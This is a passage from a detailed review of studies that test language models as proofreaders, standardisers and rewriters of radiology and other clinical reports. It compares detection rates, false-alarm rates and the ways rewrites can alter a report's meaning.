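The scores for corrected sentences are harder to trust. The usual measures compare the wording or general meaning of the model's sentence with that of a reference sentence. Ma, Wang and colleagues give the example of a correction that attributes a patient's symptoms to hepatitis A when the right answer is the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*. The sentence can still score high because nearly all the other words match. Good corrections can also score low. On MEDEC, one of the two doctors scored 0.45 and the other 0.71, while OpenAI's o1-preview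 scored 0.70. The first doctor may have worded the corrections differently from the reference sentences. The developers of MedGuards therefore added a measure that checks whether the key medical terms are right.

Models showed their most striking advantage over clinicians in oncology. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study in which Peter May and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic cancer cases. In complex discharge summaries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors, OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, and cancer specialists found 47.8% on average. The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and mismatched laboratory values. The specialists may have done so much worse than the radiologists in Cologne because complex discharge summaries contain more details to compare, and people tire of comparing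 them. The article gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because GPT-5's results on MEDEC show that a high detection rate can come with many false alarms.

The oncology study is also less encouraging than the one in Bonn for hospitals that want to keep their data in-house. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that runs on local computers, found only 35.6% of the errors, whereas in Bonn, Llama 3 was nine percentage points behind GPT-4o.

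### From prepared sets to everyday reports

Prepared sets make comparisons fair, since every model and every radiologist is tested on the same errors. They are less useful for predicting results in a hospital, because errors are much rarer in everyday work, which lowers the PPV. Half of the reports had an error in the Cologne, Guangzhou and second Wenzhou sets, and five out of six did in the Bonn set.

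Shen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, with the six examples in its prompt, had a PPV of 91.5% on the prepared set. They then gave it 800 emergency reports that no senior doctor had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists judged that 117 of these had a real error, so the PPV fell to 56.5%. Most of the more serious false alarms were proposals to add minor findings to the impression. The radiologists still considered 17 of the 90 false alarms useful, for instance because they made a very short impression clearer.

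The prepared set also had a different mix of errors from the everyday reports. Wrong-side errors were its largest class, with 18 of the 64 errors, and were among the easiest for the model to find. In the 800 everyday reports, the model found 6 wrong-side errors and 56 omissions. A prepared set with many wrong-side errors and few omissions can therefore make a checker look better than it will be in use. Shen and colleagues do not say how many errors remained in the 593 reports that the model passed.

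## Experiments in standardising terms and rewriting reports

Some systems change the doctor's text rather than only flagging errors in it. They spell out abbreviations, replace unusual terms with agreed ones, sort sentences under standard headings or write corrections. This can make a report easier to read and search, but the doctor then signs words that a model chose, and those words may not mean quite the same as the original.

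### Controlled vocabularies

Doctors learn different habits in different hospitals and often type or dictate in a hurry, so the same condition appears under many names. *Classifying medical notes into standard disease codes using Machine Learning* (2018) reports at least 13 ways of writing "hypercholesterolemia" (high cholesterol) in hospital discharge summaries.

A controlled vocabulary is a list of agreed terms, usually with each term's code, synonyms and links to related terms. Software that uses such a list can find the same code for "lung nodule" and "pulmonary nodule". RadLex, the vocabulary of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), has more than 75,000 radiology terms. SNOMED CT covers clinical medicine as a whole, including symptoms, diseases and procedures. ICD-11 is the current edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which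 sorts diagnoses into categories, mainly for statistics and administration.

Kenneth Wang, a member of the RadLex committee, told RSNA that the key purpose of RadLex is interoperability, the ability of different computer systems to exchange and use the same data. He added that standard terms make reports clearer to the doctors who read them. But a report can use approved terms throughout and still contain errors, such as describing the wrong lung.

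Even a large vocabulary misses much of what radiologists write. *LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports* (Yee) describes a January 2026 study by Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write variants and synonyms for 40,000 common RadLex terms. Gemini added 208,465 variants and 69,918 synonyms, while an earlier expansion made without a language model had added 17,515 terms.

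The researchers tested both lists on chest CT reports from South Korea, Spain, Turkey and the United States, and manually reviewed 100 reports from each of five datasets. The longer list raised the share of relevant terms that the software recognised from 64% to 81.6%, but the share of its matches that were correct fell from 100% to 94.8%. The researchers did not check the roughly 278,000 new entries individually, and those for rare terms could be less accurate.

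Yee's example of varied wording shows how such mistakes can arise. A pulmonary nodule may appear in a report as a "lung nodule", a "nodular opacity" or a "solitary pulmonary lesion". "Lung nodule" means the same thing, but an opacity is just a pale area on the image, and a lesion can be larger than a nodule. Treating all three as equivalent does little harm when researchers search an archive, but it would matter more if software replaced one with another in a patient's report.

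People can inspect a fixed list of synonyms and delete a bad one before anyone uses it, but this is harder when a model translates each term afresh. OHDSI (2025), a research network that works on common standards for health data, describes errors made by models that converted hospitals' names for imaging examinations directly into standard ones. Some models added or changed the body part or the use of contrast agent, some dropped important details, and some gave different answers for the same name.

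### Rewriting eye reports in 362 terms

In *RetSTA*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite whole reports on images of the fundus, the back of the eye, in standard terms. Existing guidelines did not cover everything that ophthalmologists describe, so the researchers first built their own vocabulary. They took the core terms from ICD-11, SNOMED CT and the American Academy of Ophthalmology's practice guidelines, then searched 451,956 real reports for frequent descriptive phrases and kept those that were accurate, clear and clinically relevant. Guided by a senior ophthalmologist, they removed duplicates and ambiguous or misleading terms, so that each clinical entity had only one name. This left 362 terms in Chinese and English.

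The training had two rounds. For the first, the researchers paired 4,000 original reports with their standardised versions and set half the pairs aside for testing. They expanded the other 2,000 pairs to 10,000 by adding typing errors, deleting punctuation, splitting long sentences, swapping synonyms, and inserting negations or words that express probability. They used these pairs to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

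In the second round, the trained model standardised 60,000 more reports. The researchers filtered out results with obvious contradictions or wrong terms, removed near-duplicates, and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the rest into English. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B again on the 60,037 pairs in both languages to produce the final model, RetSTA-7B.

Both rounds could have taught the model to change the meaning of a report. If the researchers inserted a "no" into an original report but left the standardised version unchanged, the model would learn to ignore negations. Cai and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this. In the second round, the final model learned from the output of the first, including any mistakes the filters missed.

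The researchers compared the model's wording with that of the reference version. One of their four measures, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of words in the model's text that also occur in the reference. On Chinese reports, RetSTA-7B scored 93.4 out of 100, DeepSeek-V3 82.9 and the original Qwen2.5-7B 76.8. The comparison models had the list of standard terms and five examples in their prompts.

Such a score is a poor measure of whether the meaning is preserved. If the reference is "macular oedema in the right eye" and the model writes "macular oedema in the left eye", five of the six words match. That gives a BLEU-1 of 83, about the average for DeepSeek-V3. In a 60-word report, the same mistake would lower the score by less than two points. A low score can also be misleading. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored only 20.2 on English reports, largely because it kept answering in Chinese. Cai and colleagues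 do not report having ophthalmologists check whether the rewritten reports still had the same findings.

### What experts checked in 1,618 neurology notes

A study from the University of Illinois in Chicago did include such a check, on notes rather than imaging reports. Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025), in *Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction*, standardised 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic, most of them about patients with multiple sclerosis. They prompted GPT-4o to expand abbreviations, correct spelling and grammar, sort the content under standard headings, and replace non-standard terms. The preprint, *Standardizing Physician Notes Improves Accuracy of Clinical Concept Extraction Without Information Loss*, includes the prompt.

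In each note, GPT-4o expanded an average of 12.6 abbreviations, corrected 4.9 grammatical and 3.3 spelling errors, and replaced 3.1 terms. Many of these changes look harmless, such as expanding "EOMI" to "extraocular movements are intact", which means that the eyes move normally. Replacing "feeling blue" with "symptoms of depression" is more doubtful, because the new phrase suggests an illness that the patient and doctor may not have had in mind.

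The researchers compared 100 randomly chosen notes with their rewritten versions and found no loss of clinically significant information and no invented content. This is much better evidence than word overlap, but it does not rule out serious changes in about 50 of the 1,618 notes. If 3% of all the notes had such a change, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. An earlier version of the study, *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), reports no lost detail in 20 notes, but the average rating for completeness was only 4.04 out of 5, while the ratings for spelling, organisation, abbreviations and terminology were all above 4.7. An expert and GPT-4 agreed on the ratings together.

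Hier and colleagues also tested whether a simple program could find more medical terms in the rewritten notes. The program searches for entries in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Its F1, the combined measure of sensitivity and PPV, rose from 0.40 on the original notes to 0.61 on the rewritten ones. GPT-4 had also drawn up the list of correct terms, which human experts then reviewed, so the gain may partly reflect the model's preference for the same words in both tasks. The gain shows that software can process the new wording more easily, but it doesn't show that the rewritten notes kept their original meaning.

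### Moving sentences without rewriting them

One way to lower the risk is to reorder a report's sentences without rewording them. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), Hartsock, Lam and colleagues did this with 638 CT reports by 15 radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Their system places each sentence of the findings under a standard heading, such as "Lungs" or "Kidneys". About 600 search patterns sorted 83% of the 22,270 sentences. A small Llama 3 model sorted another 12%, and a larger model based on DeepSeek-R1 sorted most of the rest.

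Moving a sentence can still change what it refers to. "Stable since prior" is clear after a sentence about a liver lesion but could mislead under another heading. The researchers therefore had the software attach such short fragments to the sentence before them.

Two radiologists who had written none of the reports reviewed 45 of them. Both judged that 31 (69%) were correctly restructured and that 2 were not. They disagreed about the other 12, mostly because a finding could reasonably go under more than one heading. They agreed that no report had lost important information or gained invented content, which is expected because the system only moves sentences.

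It is less clear that the new order helped. The radiologists agreed that one reordered report was better than the original, three were worse and 23 were about the same. The improved report was the only one whose findings were not already organised by organ. Some sentences now appeared under two headings, which made reports harder to read.

A separate part of the system reads the whole report and looks for contradictions, findings that do not fit the patient's sex, and critical findings that the radiologist apparently told nobody about. It flagged 90 of the 638 reports. The radiologists reviewed 45 of these and found a false flag in 7. In one case, the model mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and concluded that the sex was wrong.

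The reviewed sample included 41 flagged reports and only 4 unflagged ones. Since false flags can occur only in flagged reports, the false-flag rate is better calculated as 7 out of 41, or about one in six. Four unflagged reports are too few to estimate how many errors the system missed. One reviewer found a contradiction that both the system and the other reviewer had missed. The report named two different operations for the same patient: an abdominoperineal resection, which removes the rectum and anus and leaves a permanent stoma, and a low anterior resection, which usually keeps the anus.

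### Correcting in stages and leaving sums to ordinary code

Correction is harder to judge than standardisation, because the meaning is supposed to change. In *Integrating Knowledge Retrieval and Large Language Models for Clinical Report Correction*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models detect, locate and correct errors in sequence, the same three subtasks as in MEDEC. They also gave the models short statements extracted from the report, such as "lower lobe opacity", and statements from similar reports in a collection of 112,251.

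One study tested six small models on 1,622 chest X-ray reports, of which 1,110 had one planted error. The error was either an unrelated finding in place of the right one or a missing "no". Working in stages raised the correction score of Llama 3 8B from 84.3 to 94.3 out of 100. However, the score covers only the erroneous reports that the model flagged, and it measures the similarity of whole reports, so high scores are even easier to get than on MEDEC, where the score compares single sentences.

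The same model correctly judged whether a report had an error only 38% of the time, or 62% with the extra statements. Answering "error" every time would have been right for 68% of the reports. Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, did best at 80%. Human raters also judged the staged corrections more accurate, but Wu and colleagues leave assessment by radiologists to future work. Regardless of the scores, working in stages lets a hospital stop after the second and have the radiologist write the correction.

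*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that checks tables from clinical trials. It divides the work differently, with a model interpreting each label and ordinary program code checking the numbers. Suppose a table (invented for this report) has the row "Pts with any TEAE: 18 (36%)" for a group of 60 patients. The model recognises the label as the number of patients with a side effect that began during treatment. The code then calculates 100 × 18 / 60 = 30 and reports that the percentage should be 30%, with a link to the cell.

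The researchers created ten synthetic cancer trials and planted 15 discrepancies in each trial's tables. When the labels matched PROVE's vocabulary, the program found all the discrepancies without a language model. When the researchers reworded the labels, the versions without a language model found between 47% and 59%, depending on the matching method and how strictly the researchers counted a hit. With GPT-5.2 interpreting the labels, PROVE found 99% and raised no false alarms. Seven biostatisticians, who each checked one trial in limited time, found 47% on average.

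The program had rules for every kind of discrepancy that was planted, so the 99% would not apply to errors in general. The tables were also synthetic and did not concern individual patients. But the design could suit radiology reports, for instance to compare a nodule's size in the findings with its size in the impression. Weng and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o to standardise terms before applying their laterality rules. Both systems use the standardised wording only for the check and leave the original text unchanged. However, if the model misreads a label, the code will apply its calculation to the wrong number.

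### How a revision can change the meaning

Of these studies, only those by Hier and colleagues and by Hartsock and colleagues had experts compare the original and revised texts for lost or invented content. The scores for RetSTA and the F1 for the neurology notes measure how well the wording matches a reference or a vocabulary. Lee and colleagues tested whether software recognised the right terms, and PROVE's scores count numerical discrepancies. Wu and colleagues mainly measured how similar the texts were.

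Much of a report's meaning depends on small words. Wu and colleagues tested whether models noticed a missing "no", but none of these studies deliberately tested whether models keep words such as "possible" or "mild" when rewriting a report. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a related task, summarising reports for patients. The researchers swapped terms in 300 report impressions, for example "mild" for "severe" or "no evidence" for "cannot exclude". Six models summarised the original and altered versions, and GPT-5 listed the differences between the two summaries. If a changed term was missing from the list, the researchers counted it as missed.

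GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, missed 8% of the changed disease terms, 22% of the changed expressions of certainty and 24% of the changed anatomical terms. It missed changes to the word "suspicious" about half the time. These figures may be too high, because the automatic count looked for the original terms or close variants, and summaries for patients are supposed to use different words. A summary that correctly said "worrying" instead of "suspicious" could have counted as a miss. A model told to preserve every qualifier might also do better. Even so, the pattern suggests that models preserve the name of a disease more reliably than its likelihood or location.

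The models also added unsupported content. Two radiologists and GPT-5 assessed 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three found such content in 66 of them. Paschali and colleagues classified the 100 additions in these summaries. The most common type was recommendations for follow-up that the report had not made, with 45, and another 12 were expressions of certainty.

Hier and colleagues note that the abbreviation "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mental status or morphine sulfate, yet their early prompt gave "multiple sclerosis" as the example of how to expand it. This will usually be right in a clinic where most patients have that disease, but "MS normal" in an examination refers to the patient's mental state. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear.

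Near-synonyms can have very different consequences. For example, an adenoma is a benign tumour, while an adenocarcinoma is a cancer. Templates can also remove detail without introducing a wrong word. *TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spiculated 2.1 cm lesion in the right upper lobe that a template reduces to "present". Hu, Liu and colleagues test for such losses by having a model rebuild the report from the structured record and comparing the result with the original. Details missing from the record should also be missing from the rebuilt report, although the measures of fidelity again depend on how similar the wording is.

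Several of these problems can occur in a single sentence. Suppose the trainee in the invented chest CT case dictates the impression "18 mm speculated nodule RUL, poss. ca, no PE." The findings, as before, describe a spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe and no pleural effusion.

| Draft | Safe revision | Unsafe revision |
|---|---|---|
| speculated nodule | spiculated nodule | suspicious nodule |
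| RUL | right upper lobe | right upper lobe |
| poss. ca | possible cancer | lung cancer |
| no PE | no pleural effusion | no pulmonary embolism |

The safe version is "18 mm spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe, possible cancer, no pleural effusion." The findings support the corrected word and the reading of "PE" as pleural effusion rather than pulmonary embolism, and the revision keeps the word "possible" before "cancer". If the findings mentioned neither fluid nor clots, a safe revision would leave "PE" as it is and ask the trainee what it meant.

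The unsafe version reads "Suspicious 18 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, lung cancer, no pulmonary embolism." It turns a possibility into a diagnosis, which the next doctor may assume a biopsy has confirmed. It also rules out a clot in the lung arteries, which the trainee never did and which a routine chest CT may not be able to do. The word "suspicious" fits so well that nobody would guess it replaced a dictation error, and the impression no longer mentions the spiky outline. Yet a check against a vocabulary would pass the sentence, because all its terms are standard. With the safe version as the reference, 10 of the unsafe version's 14 words match, which gives a BLEU-1 of 71.

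A stricter prompt can limit such changes. In *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), researchers preparing German medical texts for translation gave GPT-4.1 a list of the typing errors and abbreviations in each text and instructed it to correct or expand only those. The model may still disobey or expand an abbreviation incorrectly. But because the permitted changes are listed, a simple program can compare the two versions and reject any change outside the listed words.

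A hospital that wants to both check reports for errors and standardise them should check the original text before standardising it. A word like "speculated" is a clue to a dictation error, and standardisation can remove the clue without correcting the error.

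## Checks on everyday reports from hospital archives

Hospitals would use a checker mostly on reports without errors. Zhou and colleagues tested models on real errors, but they built their set from reports that someone had later changed. Other groups have run a model over large batches of archived hospital reports, as doctors wrote them, and had clinicians judge the flags. In most of these studies, the clinicians read only the flagged reports. This gives the PPV but leaves the sensitivity unknown, because nobody has counted the errors in the reports the model did not flag.

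### GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports

In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on both planted errors and everyday reports. They took 10,300 head CT reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

For the first experiment, researchers made a faulty copy of each of 300 reports. They used 200 of the 600 texts to refine GPT-4's prompt and the other 400 to test it. GPT-4 found 84% of the interpretive errors (findings added, left out or replaced) and 89% of the factual errors (wrong locations or measurements). The human readers, eight in all according to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*, found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors. They took 82 to 121 seconds per report, compared with 16 for GPT-4.

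In Health Imaging's *GPT-4 can proofread radiology reports for a penny apiece*, the researchers say people do so badly at catching factual errors because these often change only a character or two and leave the surrounding sentences coherent. Even an experienced doctor can read past them. They think interpretive errors may be easier for people to notice.

The second experiment used the other 10,000 reports, which physicians had deemed free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 real errors in them, but its PPV was only 5% (a later paper from the same group gives 6%). It must have raised about 1,900 flags, nearly one for every five reports, and about 1,800 of them were false alarms.

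The researchers considered 14% of the false alarms, or about 250, potentially useful. That is more than twice the number of real errors, but a radiologist would also have had to read more than 1,500 useless flags.

Many of the false alarms seem to come from how radiologists write impressions. The researchers told AuntMinnie that an impression also ranks the findings by importance, and that GPT-4 was much better at checking whether facts matched than at judging which ones mattered. The more items an impression contained, the fewer errors GPT-4 detected and the more false alarms it raised. In Guangzhou, DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem with minor findings.

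The 96 errors also show that "deemed error-free" is a weak guarantee, since GPT-4 found errors in about 1% of these reports. The 10,000 reports contained about 110 errors if GPT-4 detected real errors as often as planted ones, and more if real errors are harder to find.

### Separating detection from verification

Better prompts alone did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues compared two prompts, one had higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity, but their F1 scores were the same. Adding examples to the prompt raised the PPV on everyday reports to 12%, but the team calculated this after rerunning only the reports already known to be false alarms, so they could not tell whether the new prompt would miss real errors that the old one had found.

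The same group then divided the work between several prompts. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) reports the results of their three-pass system. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the extractor, which trims the report. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that costs about 100 times as much per unit of text, was both the detector and the verifier, which reviews the detector's list.

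The researchers tested the system on 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, with 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They excluded any report that a physician had marked as erroneous in the database. Two physicians screened each flag, and two radiologists made the final decision. For comparison, the researchers also ran o3 with a single prompt, with and without the extractor:

| System | Real errors flagged | False alarms | PPV | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
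|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extractor and single prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Extractor, detector and verifier | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The number of reports needing human review fell from 192 to 88 (the counts in the first row add up to 191). The full system was also the cheapest, because the extractor shortens the text and the verifier runs only when the detector finds something.

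The rise from 12 to 14 errors could be due to chance. The full system found every error that the simpler ones found, so its verifier did not discard any of them. But nobody read the unflagged reports, and all three systems may have missed the same errors. The study therefore supports the claim that the extra passes did not lose any detections compared with a single prompt, but it did not measure any system's sensitivity.

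With the single prompt, the model often compared the report's header with its main text. It flagged one report because two dates of earlier scans looked contradictory, although both were legitimate. The extractor prevented such false alarms by removing the headers. The verifier dealt with statements that only seem to conflict. In one report, the chest section described the heart and great vessels as normal, while the abdominal section described a compressed vena cava, the large vein that runs through both regions. In another, the liver had normal "morphology" (shape) but contained numerous lesions.

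Two radiologists classified a random sample of 30 remaining false alarms from each system. In 16 of the full system's 30, the model had flagged acceptable wording in favor of another term. In another 13, it had reported contradictions that the text did not support, such as a conflict between two compatible statements. The last one came from an extractor error.

The researchers conclude that the system removes superficial false alarms and leaves a smaller group that needs clinical judgement. This is true but incomplete, because 23 of the 30 false alarms from the single prompt already belonged to the same two main types. If the samples are typical, the full system cut false alarms of these types from about 137 to about 72, so it also removed nearly half of the harder cases.

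Most of the expense is the radiologist's time, which the researchers priced at $4.74 a minute. At one minute per flag, reviewing 88 flags costs about $417. Each real error costs about $30 to find, compared with about $76 for the single prompt. The saving may be smaller in practice because the remaining flags are harder to judge and may take longer.

The improvement also depends on the model. When o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced o3, the full system's PPV fell to 8.1%. The researchers also tested 300 chest X-ray reports from each of two other public collections, but found only two errors in each set, too few to confirm the result. They acknowledge that the system still raises too many alerts for a busy department.

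### Two models that have to agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag a report only if two different models find the same type of error in it. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, using GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task).

The examples came mostly from GPT-4, which wrote 828 chest X-ray reports and a faulty copy of each. It also wrote faulty copies of 307 real reports. The errors were of four types:

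- Negation errors, such as "no pleural effusion" in the impression when the findings describe one.
- Left/right errors.
- Interval change errors, such as a finding that is "unchanged" in one part of the report and "increased" in the other. This class also included other altered details, such as pneumonia in one lung becoming pneumonia in both.
- Transcription errors, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion".

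The researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 80% of these reports and tested it on the rest. Its average F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.78, while GPT-4 scored 0.68. Llama improved most on transcription errors, finding 17% of them before fine-tuning and 76% after. On left/right errors, the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.77, below GPT-4 at 0.81 and BiomedBERT, a much smaller model trained on the same reports, at 0.85. These results contradict Sun and colleagues' statement that the fine-tuned Llama had the highest F1 for every type of error.

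Some of the training examples were also wrong. A radiologist and a resident checked 198 of the faulty reports to see whether GPT-4 had planted the type of error it named. It had done so in 95% of the left/right cases and 83% of the transcription cases, but in only 63% of the negation cases and 57% of the interval changes. In most of the negation cases that failed this check, GPT-4 had left a finding out of the impression instead of contradicting it.

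The fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4 then read 55,339 chest X-ray reports of heart-failure patients from a New York hospital. They agreed on a type of error in 606 reports, or 1.1%. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each type:

| Type of error flagged | Confirmed by both radiologists | Confirmed by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 42 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Left/right | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
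| Interval change | 15 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Negation | 12 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| All | 99 of 200 | 163 of 200 |

The PPV is therefore about 50% if both radiologists have to confirm an error and about 82% if one is enough. They disagreed most about interval changes, where in 31 of the 50 reports only one of them saw an error. Flags for negation errors and interval changes were the least likely to be confirmed by both radiologists, and GPT-4 had also planted these types incorrectly most often. Training on the faulty examples may explain part of this, although every flag also required agreement from GPT-4, which had no such training.

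The researchers drew 50 reports for each type, so the totals apply to all 606 flags only if the four types were equally common among them. If most flags were for transcription errors, the true PPV was higher.

RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* presents these results under the heading "LLM Performance Generalizes to Real-World Data", but the study supports this only for the positive predictive value (PPV). The radiologists reviewed a sample of the flagged reports and none of the 54,733 unflagged ones, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Reading a random thousand of the unflagged reports would have given at least a rough estimate.

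The test on prepared reports suggests that the pair misses many errors. Two models can agree on an error only if both detect it, so the pair cannot find more errors than the weaker model finds alone. GPT-4 found only 39% of the planted transcription errors, so the pair can find at most 39%. The same reasoning gives limits of 64% for interval changes, 69% for negation errors and 72% for left/right errors. The actual rates are probably lower, because the two models will not always miss the same errors. A hospital that requires the models to agree therefore gets fewer false alarms but misses more faulty reports.

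### A hospital where radiologists read every report

Wang and colleagues also measured sensitivity, because their two senior radiologists read all 95,582 reports from the Kunming hospital, whether or not a model had flagged them. The reports covered X-ray, CT and MRI examinations from March to May 2025, excluding emergency cases. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them, so routine review had apparently missed the errors in the 4,431 faulty reports.

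The researchers first compared two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3) and three American ones (Llama 4, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 10,000 of the reports. They then ran the most accurate, Qwen3, on the whole collection. It flagged 99% of the faulty reports and missed only a few dozen. Its PPV was 90%, with about 4,400 correct flags and 490 false alarms.

Qwen3 had an F1 score of 0.98 or higher on errors in wording, numbering and units, and 0.94 on laterality errors. It was less precise when it had to compare the findings with the impression. Its labels were correct 83% of the time for omissions and 75% for contradictions, which can mislead the doctor who acts on the report. Some of the wrong labels may have marked real errors of another class, because the researchers counted misclassified errors as mistakes.

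The model had its highest error rate on MRI reports of the spine, where it misclassified 2.5% of cases, compared with under 0.5% in chest X-ray reports. Wang and colleagues attribute the spine errors to the many terms that describe worn vertebrae, such as "osteophyte", "sclerosis" and "spur".

They suggest sending automatic alerts for factual slips and using flags for omissions and contradictions to prompt a second look by a radiologist. This fits the results, but they did not record how serious each error was, so the 99% counts a misnumbered list in the impression the same as a fracture reported on the wrong side.

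The researchers also ran Qwen3 on 44,839 reports from a second hospital of the same university. Balanced accuracy, which is the average detection rate across the error classes and the error-free reports, was 0.94 there and 0.98 at the first hospital. The model again did worst on spine reports, with an average F1 of 0.84. The small drop in balanced accuracy is good evidence that the model can handle reports by other radiologists. But the same two seniors labelled the reports at both hospitals, so the result does not show how well the model would agree with other experts about what counts as an error.

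The two senior radiologists often disagreed at first. Their kappa at the first hospital was 0.78. Judging by the published agreement rates, both saw an error in about 3,800 reports and only one of them did in about 2,000. After discussion they settled on 4,431 faulty reports, so they must have dismissed about 1,350 that one of them had initially considered faulty. If all of those had counted, Qwen3's sensitivity could not have been higher than about 84%, because it flagged too few reports to cover them all. Many of the dismissed errors were probably not errors, but its 99% sensitivity holds only for the agreed list, and a stricter pair of radiologists might have kept more of the disputed cases.

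The researchers chose the model using 10,000 reports that were also part of the final evaluation, which could make the result slightly too good. The effect should be minor, because these were only about a tenth of the collection. Qwen3's accuracy on the 10,000 reports was 0.96, barely better than that of a program that never flags anything, which would be correct on about 95.4% of the full collection. On the full collection, Qwen3's accuracy was 0.99. The 10,000 reports included a larger share of MRI reports, which were harder, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between the two scores. The prompt or the scoring method may have changed in between.

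The comparison with radiologists favours the model for several reasons. Qwen3 and three radiologists read 300 reports, all of which had at least one error. They had to find each error and put it in the right one of five classes:

| Reader | Errors found and correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 320 of 335 (96%) |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 223 (67%) |
| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 178 (53%) |
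| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 152 (45%) |

A radiologist who noticed an error but called it a contradiction instead of an omission got no credit, although the distinction would make little difference to a patient. The radiologists had practised the scheme on only five reports and worked without the images they would normally have. The set contained no error-free reports, so there was no penalty for flagging too much. In this comparison, Qwen3 applied the classification scheme to text better and about ten times faster than the three radiologists did, but this does not show that the model is a better reviewer of reports in practice.

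### Detecting left/right errors

Laterality errors are easier to study in archives because they leave less room for disagreement. Weng and colleagues had one radiologist read 10,000 X-ray reports from the three Taiwanese branches together with the doctors' orders. The radiologist found laterality errors in 120 reports, or 1.2%. The rate was 1.5% for reports covering several examinations and 0.6% for the others. A second radiologist labelled 500 of the reports independently and disagreed about only one.

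The researchers developed their methods at two of the branches and tested them on 1,804 reports from the third, 18 of which had an error. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Method | Errors found (of 18) | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Rules with handwritten exceptions | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Rules after GPT-4o standardises the terms | 16 | 7 | 70% |
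| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 | 22% |
| ClinicalBERT | 12 | about 240 | 5% |

GPT-4o found 16 of the 18 errors whether it judged the reports itself or only prepared the text for the rules, but it raised eight times as many false alarms when it judged them itself. With so few errors, the differences in detection are uncertain, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4o alone made 59 mistakes, including the two missed errors. In 28 cases, it misread a normal style of reporting, such as describing both sides together. In 11, it flagged a real problem of another kind, such as a report that did not cover everything the doctor ordered. In nine, its reasoning was inconsistent, and in some of these it stated that there was no laterality error but flagged the report anyway. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, but they would probably need a clearer definition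 of the task to stop flagging other problems.

Combining GPT-4o with rules caused five new false alarms. Radiologists sometimes mention the healthy side for comparison, and the rules flagged this as an error. The version without GPT-4o had not raised these alarms because the dictionary lacked the plural forms that the radiologists used. GPT-4o changed the plurals to singulars, which the rules recognised.

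A model can also check the flags of an older program. *Assessing Laterality Errors in Radiology* (2024) tested ATARI, a prototype that can read the report and the images, on flags from mPower, the commercial tool whose laterality flags were wrong 64% of the time. ATARI recognised 115 of 118 false alarms using only the text, and 116 using the images as well.

If ATARI also kept every real error, it would raise mPower's PPV from 36% to about 96%. But its score on false alarms doesn't show whether it keeps real errors, since a program that dismissed every flag would get all 118 false alarms right. A second check also can't recover errors that mPower never flagged. Access to the images may matter more than the small gain in this test suggests, because it could reveal a report that names the wrong side throughout.

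### Why the PPV can be 6% or 90%

The PPV was about 6% for a single prompt on the Boston reports and 90% for Qwen3 in Kunming. Both figures can be correct, because the PPV depends on how common errors are, how often the checker raises a false alarm and what the reviewers count as an error.

Weng and colleagues' results show how much the first factor, the rarity of errors, can matter. They also tested GPT-4o on 1,778 prepared reports, half of which had a planted laterality error. Its PPV was 98% on the prepared reports and 22% on everyday reports, although its sensitivity was similar (95% and 89%). It raised a false alarm in about 2% of the error-free prepared reports. If only 1% of reports had contained errors, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have given a PPV of about 32%. Rarity explains most of the drop. The rest comes mainly from a higher false-alarm rate on everyday reports,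 about 3%, probably because they contain more unusual but legitimate wording.

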